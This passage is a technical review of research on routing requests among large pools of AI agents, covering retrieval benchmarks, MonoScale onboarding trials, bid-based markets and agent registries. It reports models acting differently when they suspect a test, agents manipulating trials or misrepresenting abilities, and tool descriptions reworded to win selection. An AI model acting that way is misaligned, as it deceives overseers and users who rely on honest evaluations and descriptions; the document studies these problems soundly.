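*Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025) puts agents and tools in one searchable list and links each tool to the agent that owns it. For each request, the system ranks agents and tools together, then works down the list, replacing each tool with its owner, until it has enough different agents. For example, a request to email the team could match the productivity assistant through its "send email" tool.

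*Agent-as-a-Graph* (Nizar, Lumer and colleagues, 2025) adds one step that gives matches with agents' own descriptions 1.5 times the weight of matches with tools. Both papers come from the same team at PricewaterhouseCoopers and use the same benchmark of 70 tool servers (treated as agents), 527 tools and 95 questions. MCPZero and ScaleMCP are earlier search methods. The table gives the share of suitable agents among the first one, three and five results.

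| Method | First result | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MCPZero | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ScaleMCP | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Tool-to-Agent Retrieval | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Agent-as-a-Graph | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With all eight embedding models tested, searching tools and agents together found more of the suitable agents than MCPZero did. Gillespie and Perry's embedding searches of their 110-agent catalogue also worked better with individual tools than with whole agents.

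The extra weighting is less convincing. It raised recall in the first five results from 0.83 to 0.85 but lowered it for the first result from 0.61 to 0.53, so it would be more useful for a router that makes a shortlist than for one that takes the top result. The team also chose the weight of 1.5 from seven settings using the same 95 questions, so the reported results are probably better than it would achieve on new questions.

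A pool of 70 is too small to show whether the method works among thousands of agents. The method also depends on knowing each agent's tools. Tool servers publish their tools, but an A2A card doesn't have to list them. A router would then have to search the card's list of abilities, which the provider may have written to attract requests.

### Ranking experts by their past answers

The Million LLMs track was part of the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search methods on shared data from NIST, the US standards institute. Participants had to rank 1,131 language models by how well each would answer a new question. They were given the models' answers to about 15,000 earlier questions and a measure of how confident each model had been in its wording, but no descriptions of the models.

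*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the track's organisers simulated 1,131 specialised "experts", since that many real ones would be hard to obtain. All the experts used the same language model but drew on different sets of web pages. To answer a question, the system found the 2,000 most relevant pages in the whole collection. For each expert, it then gave the language model up to three of those pages from the expert's set and recorded the answer as that expert's. An expert with none of the 2,000 pages in its set gave a standard reply.

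Six groups submitted 19 rankings. The best had an nDCG@10 of 0.174, followed by 0.169 and 0.168, and the worst had 0.055. One group scored up to 0.168 by searching past answers individually and crediting each match to the expert who gave it, but scored 0.106 when it combined all of an expert's answers into one profile. Tool-to-Agent Retrieval also benefits from searching small pieces of evidence before it picks an owner.

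However, the scores come from only 16 questions. NIST's assessors wrote 50 questions that three ordinary language models had failed to answer well, and provided correct answers for 37 of them. For only 16 of those, at least one expert gave a relevant answer. A change of about 0.1 in the score for a single question would close the gap between first and third place. The organisers had planned for people to judge the experts' answers, but GPT-5 did so instead, by comparing them with the correct answers.

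The scores are unsettled. Gabrielle Poerwawinata and Jingfen Qiao, who participated as a team, report in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) that the version they submitted had an nDCG@10 of 0.123, while their best version reached 0.370, twice the official winning score.

They also found that an expert's overall statistics were more useful than the question's content. A router that relied mainly on overall statistics would give similar rankings for every question, as learned routers that favour strong models do. In this track, the statistics may have been more useful partly because the simulated experts' collections ranged from roughly 1,000 to 100,000 pages, and an expert with more pages is more likely to have a relevant one.

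The track has one advantage over Wu and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-5 graded every expert on every test question, so no good expert was left out because a search missed it. The results show that researchers can rank more than a thousand candidates from past answers alone, but the methods they tried fell far short of a perfect ranking on these hard questions.

But since all the experts share a language model, the best one is usually whichever has the right page. The task is closer to finding the right collection of pages than to judging which agent is most skilled. Real agents also differ in their models, tools and harnesses, so their past results might be either more or less informative than these experts', and the track can't show which. It also didn't vary the number of experts, so it can't show whether the task gets harder as a pool grows.

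The track also used far more past answers than an operator could collect from full agents. Each of the 1,131 experts answered about 15,000 questions, for a total of about 17 million answers, although many were standard replies that took no work to produce.

### What happens as a registry grows

Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues tested registries of different sizes. They generated 1,000 agent cards, including 150 "twins" that share another agent's speciality but differ in details that matter to the request. Each of 250 requests had one correct agent. GPT-4o-mini chose either from all the cards or from a shortlist of up to ten that SSR had found.

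| Cards | Correct, all cards | Correct, shortlist | Input tokens, all cards | Input tokens, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 771 | 771 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 6,481 | 769 |
| 500 | 97.6% | 100% | 31,890 | 767 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 100% | 63,645 | 767 |

With 1,000 cards, shortlisting cut the input by 98.8% and the average time from 2.6 seconds to 0.8. It also avoided a small loss of accuracy of six requests out of 250.

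In Li's experiments, the same model was only about 20% accurate with 200 skills. Pool size can't explain the difference, because this pool was five times larger. The requests here included the details that distinguished the correct agent from all the others, so a keyword search ranked that agent in the top ten every time. Li's libraries had many skills that were hard to tell apart. A large registry therefore isn't necessarily hard to search if each request clearly matches one card.

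For the second test, which used natural text, Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues took 200 real search queries from MS MARCO, a public test collection, and treated short passages as if they were agent cards. From a shortlist of up to 20 passages, GPT-4o-mini had to choose one that human assessors had marked as relevant to the query. The table shows the share of queries for which it chose correctly.

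| Passages | All passages | SSR shortlist | BM25 shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| 5,000 | all requests failed | 88.5% | 89.5% |

With 5,000 passages, flat routing stopped working entirely. None of the 200 requests got an answer, probably because the prompt, at about 448,000 tokens, exceeded the model's limit. A model with a larger context window would get past this limit, but processing the whole registry for every request would take a lot of compute.

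With up to 500 passages, showing the model all of them was two or three points more accurate than shortlisting, because a search sometimes misses the right passage. By 1,000 passages, the difference had disappeared. In this test, the main benefit of shortlisting from a pool of a few hundred was therefore its lower cost.

The shortlists also became less accurate as the pool grew. With 100 passages, SSR missed the right passage for four of the 200 queries, and the model chose correctly whenever the right passage was on the list. With 5,000, SSR missed it for ten queries, and the model chose wrongly for another 13. The retrieval gap grew from 2 to 5 percentage points, and the confusion gap from zero to 6.5. A larger pool has more passages that resemble the right one, so the average shortlist grew from about four passages to 19. Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been good answers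 that no assessor had marked.

Search itself got much worse in a far larger pool. Among the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, top-ten recall was 39% for BM25 and 34% for SSR. A method that almost always finds the right candidate among 1,000 can therefore fail among millions, although few registries will be that large and passages are not agent cards.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, report a much steeper decline with far fewer candidates. The team, which is not the one behind China Mobile's router, simulated up to 4,000 agents and counted how often the first result was correct. The two standard methods, BM25 and embedding search, both did substantially worse as the number of agents grew. With 4,000 agents, BM25 was right 35% of the time and embedding search 36%, compared with 58% for the team's own method.

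One method gives each agent a short code. It splits the agent's embedding into several parts, assigns each part to a group of similar parts, and uses the group numbers as the code. Four parts with 16 groups each would give 65,536 possible codes. A model then learns to produce the right agent's code directly from a request. When new agents are added, the model trains on them along with examples of older agents, so that it still produces the right codes for the older ones.

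The 22-point advantage is large, but its cause is unclear. Guo and colleagues trained their model on examples that link requests to agents, and they give little detail about the simulated agents, the requests or how much training the embedding search had. If the embedding search had less training than their model, that could explain much of the difference. Agents with very similar descriptions could also end up with the same code, leaving the model no way to choose between them. The simulation also counts a choice as correct if it matches the intended agent, without running any agents.

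## Adding unfamiliar agents to a working team

A search can find an agent whose card suits a request, but when that agent first joins a team, the router has no record of its work. Researchers call this period the cold start. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it by adding agents one at a time to a working team.

The router is an LLM that splits a question into subtasks, gives each subtask to an agent and puts together a final answer. The team starts with three agents, for web search, documents and coding, and grows to ten. Three of the added agents largely repeat the first three (a second search agent, for example). The others specialise in mathematics, reasoning, images, and video and audio. The questions come from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that usually take several steps and tools to answer.

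### Ten agents without preparation

At first, Shao and colleagues simply gave the router the newcomers' cards. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, accuracy fell from 55.8% with five agents to 49.1% with ten. With Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, accuracy fell from 44.8% with three agents to 42.4% with ten. The table converts their results to correct answers out of 165.

| Router | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
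|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, unprepared | 85 | 92 | 90 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, unprepared | 100 | 108 | 87 | 95 |
| Qwen3-30B, unprepared | 74 | 72 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen3-30B, prepared with MonoScale | 74 | 78 | 81 | 91 |

The drop is 11 questions for DeepSeek but only four for Qwen3. To see how much scores vary by chance, Shao and colleagues ran the prepared system three times on 40 of the questions. The number of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 with five or ten agents and 0.6 with seven. Scaled up to 165 questions, the larger standard deviation becomes 2.3, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3.

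However, three runs give only a rough estimate. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models with web search 64 times on every GAIA question. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.3 questions for one run and 4.6 for the difference between two runs.

By that measure, the four-question drop could easily be chance. DeepSeek's 11-question drop would be unusual between two pool sizes chosen in advance, but it starts from DeepSeek's best result, which luck probably raised (the optimizer's curse). DeepSeek lost only four questions from three agents to ten. Gemini 3 Pro's 21-question drop from five agents to seven is too large to be chance, though it regained eight with ten agents.

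All three routers did slightly worse with ten agents than with three. Together they got 13 fewer questions right, while chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 8. The seven extra agents therefore brought unprepared routers little or no benefit, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

A larger team can miss an answer that a smaller one finds, as happened with a question about the bird species in a video. In the team of three, one agent found a page that mentioned rockhopper penguins and used it to answer correctly. In the team of ten, a search agent found the video and passed only its address to the new multimedia agent. YouTube blocked the download, and the multimedia agent guessed emperor penguins. Even a strong router like Gemini 3 Pro, which was used here, could not have predicted from the agent's card that its YouTube downloads would fail.

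### Trial tasks and written lessons

MonoScale gives the router some experience with each newcomer before users depend on it. An LLM reads the cards of the newcomer and the existing agents, then writes about 50 trial tasks meant to reveal what the newcomer does well and badly. The system keeps a task only if it has a definite answer and the team can carry it out. The router then attempts each task four times, which makes about 200 runs per newcomer.

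Next, an LLM compares the successful and failed runs and writes lessons about when to use or avoid an agent. It adds them to the router's memory, a text that the router reads when it handles a request. The router's model doesn't change. In one set of trials, for example, the router learned that the new image agent could read figures in scientific papers. It later had that agent check a paper's figures and correctly identified the material under study as diamond. An unprepared router relied on text searches and incorrectly answered silicon.

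The system drafts several versions of the memory and rejects any that contradict earlier lessons. It always includes a fallback version that forbids the router to use the new agent. It then picks the version with the best expected performance, as long as that version doesn't change the router's choices too much.

If all four runs of a task fail, the system discards the task because it may be unsolvable. But when a broken newcomer looks so suitable that the router picks it all four times, discarding the task also discards the evidence against the newcomer.

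### How much the preparation helped

With ten agents, the prepared Qwen3 router answered 91 questions correctly (55.2%). That is 17 more than it answered with three agents and 21 more than the unprepared router answered with the same ten. Both differences are much larger than chance would normally produce. The prepared router about matched GPT-5 with three agents, which answered 90 correctly, but Gemini 3 Pro outperformed it at three of the four pool sizes without any preparation.

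Shao and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. One version left out the lessons from failures, and another replaced the tailored trial tasks with 50 generic ones.

| Preparation of the Qwen3 router | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78 | 81 | 91 |
| No lessons from failures | 75 | 84 | 66 |
| Generic trial tasks | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| None | 72 | 76 | 70 |

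The three kinds of preparation gave similar results with five and seven agents. With ten agents, the router that had learned only from successes did no better than the unprepared router, so knowing when to avoid an agent seems to matter most. With generic tasks, about half of the benefit remained.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 11.7% with three agents to 19.9% with ten. In a further test, adding ten more agents raised it to 23.4%. Shao and colleagues report no results for an unprepared router with these larger teams, so the gains may come partly or wholly from the agents themselves. The last ten agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, which makes this explanation more likely.

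### Newcomers that don't work

In another test, four of the seven newcomers were faulty:

- The search agent's tools always returned an error.
- The coding agent could not run code, although its card described it as an expert.
- The document agent could not open documents, but its other tools worked.
- The multimedia agent advertised video skills and had only audio tools.

As this team grew, accuracy fell sharply even with Gemini 3 Pro as the router, while accuracy with the prepared Qwen3 router stayed stable, improving slightly. Shao and colleagues also gave an unprepared Qwen3 router three attempts at each question and counted the best one, but this did not reliably prevent a decline.

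Faulty tools can greatly reduce an agent's performance even without a routing mistake. In *ARE* (2025), which tests agents in simulated environments, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2 when its tools worked normally and 8.1 when tool errors and random events were frequent. A router that learns which agents to avoid can prevent some of this loss. But most of the faults in the MonoScale test produced an explicit error every time. An agent that returned plausible wrong answers, or failed only occasionally, would be harder to detect in 200 runs.

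### The proof that performance never falls

Shao and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, adding an agent never lowers the router's expected performance J, the share of tasks that the team solves on average.

The first assumption is that a newcomer has no effect on plans that don't use it, and that the mix of tasks stays the same. A router that ignores the newcomer and otherwise follows its old policy then does exactly as well as before:

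J(new pool, fallback) = J(old pool, old memory).

The second assumption is that the fallback is always one of the options. Because the system picks the memory with the highest J,

J(new pool, chosen memory) ≥ J(new pool, fallback) = J(old pool, old memory).

The same argument applies to each agent added later. Similarly, a router with correct posterior means cannot do worse with a larger pool, because it can still make its old choice.

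The proof holds even if the trial tasks and lessons are poor. If every lesson were harmful, the system would choose the fallback each time and performance would stay level. The proof also holds without the limit on how much the router's choices can change, and that limit restricts the possible gains. The limit uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If it were set at 0.1, the router could use the newcomer in at most about 10% of its plans at first, however good the newcomer was.

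Shao and colleagues checked the first assumption by running the same plans for 100 questions before and after the team grew. The plans gave 19 correct answers before and 21 after. This shows no sign of interference, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a change of a few percentage points. The assumption fails if the owner of an existing agent changes that agent.

As for the second assumption, the router never used an agent marked as forbidden in its memory. In a pool of thousands, though, the memory could fill up with prohibitions, and the forbidden agents' cards would still lengthen the prompt and might affect other choices. Leaving those cards out of the prompt would be safer.

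### What 50 trial tasks can establish

The proof also requires the system to know each memory's true J, but in practice the system must estimate it from a limited number of trials. Suppose the system compares a new memory with the fallback on 50 tasks, once each, and the two lead to different results on one task in eight. The estimated difference then has a standard error of √(0.125/50), or 5 percentage points. If the new memory is actually two points worse, it will still look better than the fallback 34% of the time. With five such memories and independent errors, at least one will look better 88% of the time, and the system will then choose a memory that is worse than the fallback.

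MonoScale's trials may also favour the new agent. The tasks are designed to involve it, so a memory that relies heavily on that agent may do better in the trials than on ordinary requests. The system also evaluates the lessons with the same runs it used to write them, which favours lessons that happen to fit those runs.

A more cautious system would keep the fallback unless the new memory was better by more than chance could explain. But a standard test with 50 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more, so the system would reject many useful newcomers. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 2,450 tasks. The guarantee would also become probabilistic. With a 1% risk of a harmful update per newcomer, an operator who added 1,000 agents could expect about ten harmful updates.

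*MonoScale*'s lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning states that expected performance "can never drop merely because a specialist was added". This is true of the idealised system in the proof, but not of one that relies on 50 trial tasks. Measured scores can also fall when expected performance doesn't. With six agents, MonoScale's score on GAIA fell by two questions. Shao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the router splitting tasks too finely and running out of tool calls, but a two-question drop could also be chance.

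### Preparing a router for 1,000 agents

At 200 runs per agent, preparing a router for 1,000 agents takes 200,000 runs. Shao and colleagues put the cost at about $19.50 per agent, or $19,500 in total. Each new agent's runs take 10 to 15 minutes when done in parallel. If the agents join one at a time, as in MonoScale, adding all 1,000 takes seven to ten days.

Many companies could afford that, but the router would also have to use what it had learned, and MonoScale's memory has a fixed maximum length. Shao and colleagues expect that a pool of hundreds or thousands of agents would need a search step to shortlist candidates first.

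Several researchers have looked for cheaper ways to collect a router's first records. *EvoRoute* (2026) ran 50 generic tasks with a randomly chosen language model at each step, which produced about 480 records for $28.80. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, however, fewer than half would have even one record. The router in *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) doesn't need correct answers, because it looks up how its candidates responded to similar questions. But it chooses between only two candidates, and each additional one would have to answer all the starting questions.

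Operators could also share what their routers learn. Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the memory that Qwen3 had built up. With ten agents, Gemini 3 Flash answered 97 GAIA questions correctly using that memory, compared with 103 using its own. They did not test it with ten agents and no memory, so it is unclear how much either memory helped.

Another option is adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to how the agent did on earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a version in which an agent of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

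p = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)).

A question's information value is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing it. This value is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9, so the system asks questions that the agent is about equally likely to pass or fail. It updates its estimate of θ after each answer.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated an agent's score on 500 programming tasks from its results on 25 of them. The average error was 3.2 percentage points when the 25 tasks were chosen adaptively, compared with 7.0 points for the simple success rate on 25 random tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that an agent's model and harness alone predict its ability about as well as its results on ten random tasks, but an A2A card doesn't have to list the model or the harness.

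These methods measure overall ability, whereas routing requires knowing which tasks each agent suits. They could still help an operator decide which newcomers to put through a full set of trials. Testing 1,000 agents on 25 tasks each and then running MonoScale's trials for the best 100 would take 45,000 runs, instead of 200,000 to run those trials for all 1,000. The operator might lose some specialists, because an agent that excels at one job can have a low overall score.

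An agent's owner can also adapt the agent itself to the job. In *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a coding agent does this by changing the new agent and its harness, using a few dozen example cases. A router's operator usually can't change someone else's agent this way.

### Testing again after every update

The 200,000 runs cover only one version of each agent. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 new versions a week. Other kinds of agent may change less often. But even at 1.5 versions a week, repeating MonoScale's trials for each new version of 1,000 agents would take 300,000 runs and cost about $29,000 every week.

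An operator can't assume that updates are improvements. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, all running the same model. Success on 50 programming tasks did not improve significantly, but later releases used many more tokens. Every decline in quality they describe got past the project's automated checks, so a provider may release a worse agent without noticing. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), common evaluation tools measure quality at one point in time and have no formal method for detecting a decline between versions.

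Detecting a small decline in an agent's performance takes many test runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point change takes about nine full runs, or 4,500 task attempts, for each version. A router that keeps learning from live results and gives old results less weight avoids some of this testing, but users get worse results after a decline until the router adjusts.

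### Agents that behave differently in trials

Trials can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may not perform as it would in real use (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The evidence on how often this matters is mixed and mostly concerns safety, not skill. In *SayDo* (2026), where models faced hazardous robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual.

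Providers could exploit trials even if their models never recognise a test. A provider that identified the trial period could run its agent on an expensive model until the agent had a good record, then switch to a cheaper model without changing the agent's card. Shao and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could also manipulate its trials to bias the router's memory. Operators can make trials harder to spot by basing them on past requests and mixing them with ordinary work. They can also keep checking a sample of each agent's results after it joins.

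## Bids and markets in which agents compete to be chosen

In the systems described so far, a router gathers information about the agents and then chooses one. It could instead announce each task and let agents reply with offers. The router then doesn't need information about every agent in the pool, but it must judge how reliable the offers are.

### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out the classic version of this idea for networks of computers. A computer that has a task to hand out acts as its manager, and the exchange has three steps:

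1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** An idle computer that meets the conditions compares the announcements it has received and bids on the task it ranks highest.
3. **Award.** The manager gives the task to the best bidder or bidders, before the deadline if a bid is already good enough.

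Smith's example is a network that maps traffic over a large area. A manager announces that it needs sensor data from area A, and only computers with a sensor in that area may bid. Each computer sends its bid to the nearest manager, listing its position and sensors. Each manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area.

A new computer can join by listening for announcements and bidding, so nobody has to describe it to the others first. Bids can also contain information that quickly goes out of date on an agent card, such as how busy an agent is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for LLM agents in which a bid includes the agent's confidence, expected cost and expected time.

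An agent's stated confidence is a less reliable basis for choosing it than the facts in Smith's bids. His computers reported their positions and sensors, and they were designed to cooperate. Confidence is a forecast, which may be wrong even if the agent is honest, and a provider paid per task earns more when its agent reports high confidence.

The number of messages also grows with the pool. If each agent reads a 200-token request, collecting 1,000 bids takes 200,000 tokens, about three times what Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues' router needed to read 1,000 agent cards. Smith limited the traffic by setting conditions for bidders, letting only idle computers bid, and skipping the announcement when the manager already knew a suitable contractor. When the network was busy, idle computers announced themselves instead. A manager can also send the announcement only to a shortlist, but the search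 that produces the shortlist might miss the best agent.

### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of this kind on 100 programming tasks. Before a coding agent started, a second agent running the same model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance that the coding agent would succeed.

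| Model | Average forecast | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |

An auction that trusted these forecasts would give nearly every task to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved the fewest.

A router could correct the forecasts by comparing each model's past forecasts with its results, a process called calibration. This would remove the exaggeration, but it can't add information that the forecasts lack. When one task that a model solved was compared with one that it failed, its forecast was higher for the solved task only 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. After calibration, each model's bids would therefore stay fairly close to its average success rate, and the auction would mostly choose GPT-5.2-Codex. A router with the same records could do that without collecting bids.

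Even an informative forecast may not help a router choose between agents, because a task that is hard for one may be hard for all of them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models on simulated household tasks. In about 83% of pairs of tasks, the models' early confidence was higher for the task they tended to solve. But when they attempted the same task several times, their confidence at the first step did not predict which attempts would succeed.

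Letting agents start work before they bid isn't a dependable solution either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting success as they worked through programming tasks, while Claude models became worse and more overconfident.

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, ran auctions with and without calibration. Their system splits a request into steps, asks each candidate how confident it is about each step, and corrects the answers using results from public benchmarks. The highest bid wins, where a bid is

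confidence^γ − β × cost.

Setting γ below 1 makes small differences between high confidences matter less, and β sets how much cost counts. Each test had only two candidates. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | Best single model | Auction, raw bids | Auction, calibrated bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
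| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests with raw bids, but better on all five with calibrated bids. Not all of that gain came from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps added 1.9 points and telling the system which of its answers were correct added another 1.2, which leaves about 0.7 for the auction itself. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it.

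Training can make models much better at judging their own ability. *DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) arranges five Qwen2.5 models from smallest to largest. Each model either answers a question or replies "I don't know", which passes the question to the next one. The largest model has to answer. In training, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal √(1 − α), where α is the weight given to cost. When α is 0.5, a refusal gets about 0.71, so a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only if its chance of being right is above about 71%.

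At that setting, the system was 77% accurate, matching GraphRouter, the best central router in the comparison, at 30% lower cost. On a combined score (accuracy minus α times cost), it got 0.61 and GraphRouter got 0.53. When Zheng and colleagues removed two of the five models without retraining the others, the system's score fell only to 0.60. In a separate test, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted whether it could answer a question 80% of the time. An outside classifier of similar size was right 71% of the time and a much smaller one 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

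A chain of five models is much easier to organise than a large market. Each model in the chain is usually better than the one before, so nobody has to compare bids from similar agents. In a chain of 1,000 agents, hundreds could refuse a question before one answers it, and Zheng and colleagues treat the cost of a refusal as negligible. Their training also rewards refusals, but in an open market an agent that declines a task usually earns nothing, so its provider has a reason to bid on any task the agent might solve.

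### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which agents represent both buyers and sellers. In the main version, agents for 100 customers order food from agents for 300 restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

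An order has value only if it meets all the customer's requirements. Its value is then twice the average price of the dishes, and the customer gains that value minus the price paid. If the order doesn't meet the requirements, the customer loses the price paid. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

When each customer's agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare of about 2,200. In the next experiment, the agents used an ordinary keyword search, and the number of results they saw ranged from three to 100. Welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives approximate figures from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the study.

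| Customer's agent | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

Most of the agents contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers still did worse with 100 results than with three. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted restaurants that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill an agent's context and make the first offers more likely to be poor. They also think the design of their market may be partly responsible.

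The scoring makes the decline look steep. At average prices, a customer gains as much from a suitable order as they lose from an unsuitable one, so switching from a suitable order to an unsuitable one reduces welfare by twice that amount. If about a third of customers switched, that alone could cut welfare by 65%. The number of restaurants stayed at 300, so the experiment shows the effect of a longer list of results, not of a larger market. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

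The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first, but GPT-4.1 chose the first of three contractors only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). The reported shares are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 93.3% for the first offer and 6.7% for the third would then be 14 purchases and one, too few for a precise ratio.

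The researchers used identical businesses to test whether the order of search results affected an agent's choice, and found little effect in the leading models. If the offers were also identical, accepting the first one was reasonable. But when offers differ, agents that accept the first one give businesses more reason to reply quickly than to improve their service.

### Descriptions written to win selection

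Sellers can also compete through the wording of their descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found that rewording a tool's description could lead two models to use it more than ten times as often as an identical tool with the original description. The size of the effect varied across the ten models they tested. Bansal and colleagues found that false claims in restaurants' descriptions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but easily misled some other models.

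A provider has more to gain from such wording in a large pool. Suppose it multiplies an agent's weight under Luce's choice rule by ten. Against one equally good rival, the agent's share of tasks rises from 50% to 91%, which is less than double. Against 99 such rivals, it rises from 1% to 9.2%, about ninefold. The agent must also be shortlisted before any router considers it, and the search that produces the shortlist usually uses only descriptions. Improving the agent itself takes more work and brings in more tasks only if routers can detect the improvement. If every provider exaggerates, none gains much and the descriptions become less useful to everyone.

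### Registries and payment by results

One proposed remedy is a registry that checks what providers publish. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry in which each entry states an agent's abilities and permissions in a fixed format. The registry stores a digital fingerprint of the entry, so anyone can detect a later change to it. It also links test results to a particular version of the agent and records in a permanent log when a version is withdrawn.

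A signature can prove who published an entry, but not that its claims are true. Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only how well a system finds the right agent, using eight agents and 24 requests. A search of the agent cards ranked the right agent first for 83.3% of requests. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, this fell to 73.6%, and the average time rose from 0.57 seconds to 101 seconds. The drop is only two or three requests, so it may be chance, but the interviews didn't solve the problem. The researchers noticed agents misrepresenting their abilities to get selected, and they have not yet tested defences against this.

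Another remedy is to make providers pay for failures. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes this and gives a hypothetical example in which two agents bid for a currency trade. Each puts down a deposit, and they promise accuracies of 99.97% and 99.95%.

Suppose a provider earns $1 for a success and loses a $3 deposit for a failure. Ignoring running costs, bidding is profitable only if the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time. If Gemini 3 Pro bid on the programming tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' test, of which it solved 22%, its provider would lose an average of $2.12 per task. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to correct the agent's forecasts, but users would suffer failures until it did.

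Deposits work only if someone can reliably judge the results, and promises of very high accuracy are hard to check. Even if an agent never failed, it would take about 10,000 tasks to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy was at least 99.97%.

### Reputation and the newcomer's problem

A reputation record replaces an agent's claims with its past results. Zhou and colleagues' calibration, which corrects bids from models that tend to overpromise, gives some evidence that past results help. Popularity is a weaker kind of record. Pautsch and colleagues warn that agents that recommend one another could keep mediocre ones popular, and cite research showing that different measures of a software package's popularity disagree. Kahana and colleagues' "hidden gems" also show that the best models can have fewer downloads than worse ones.

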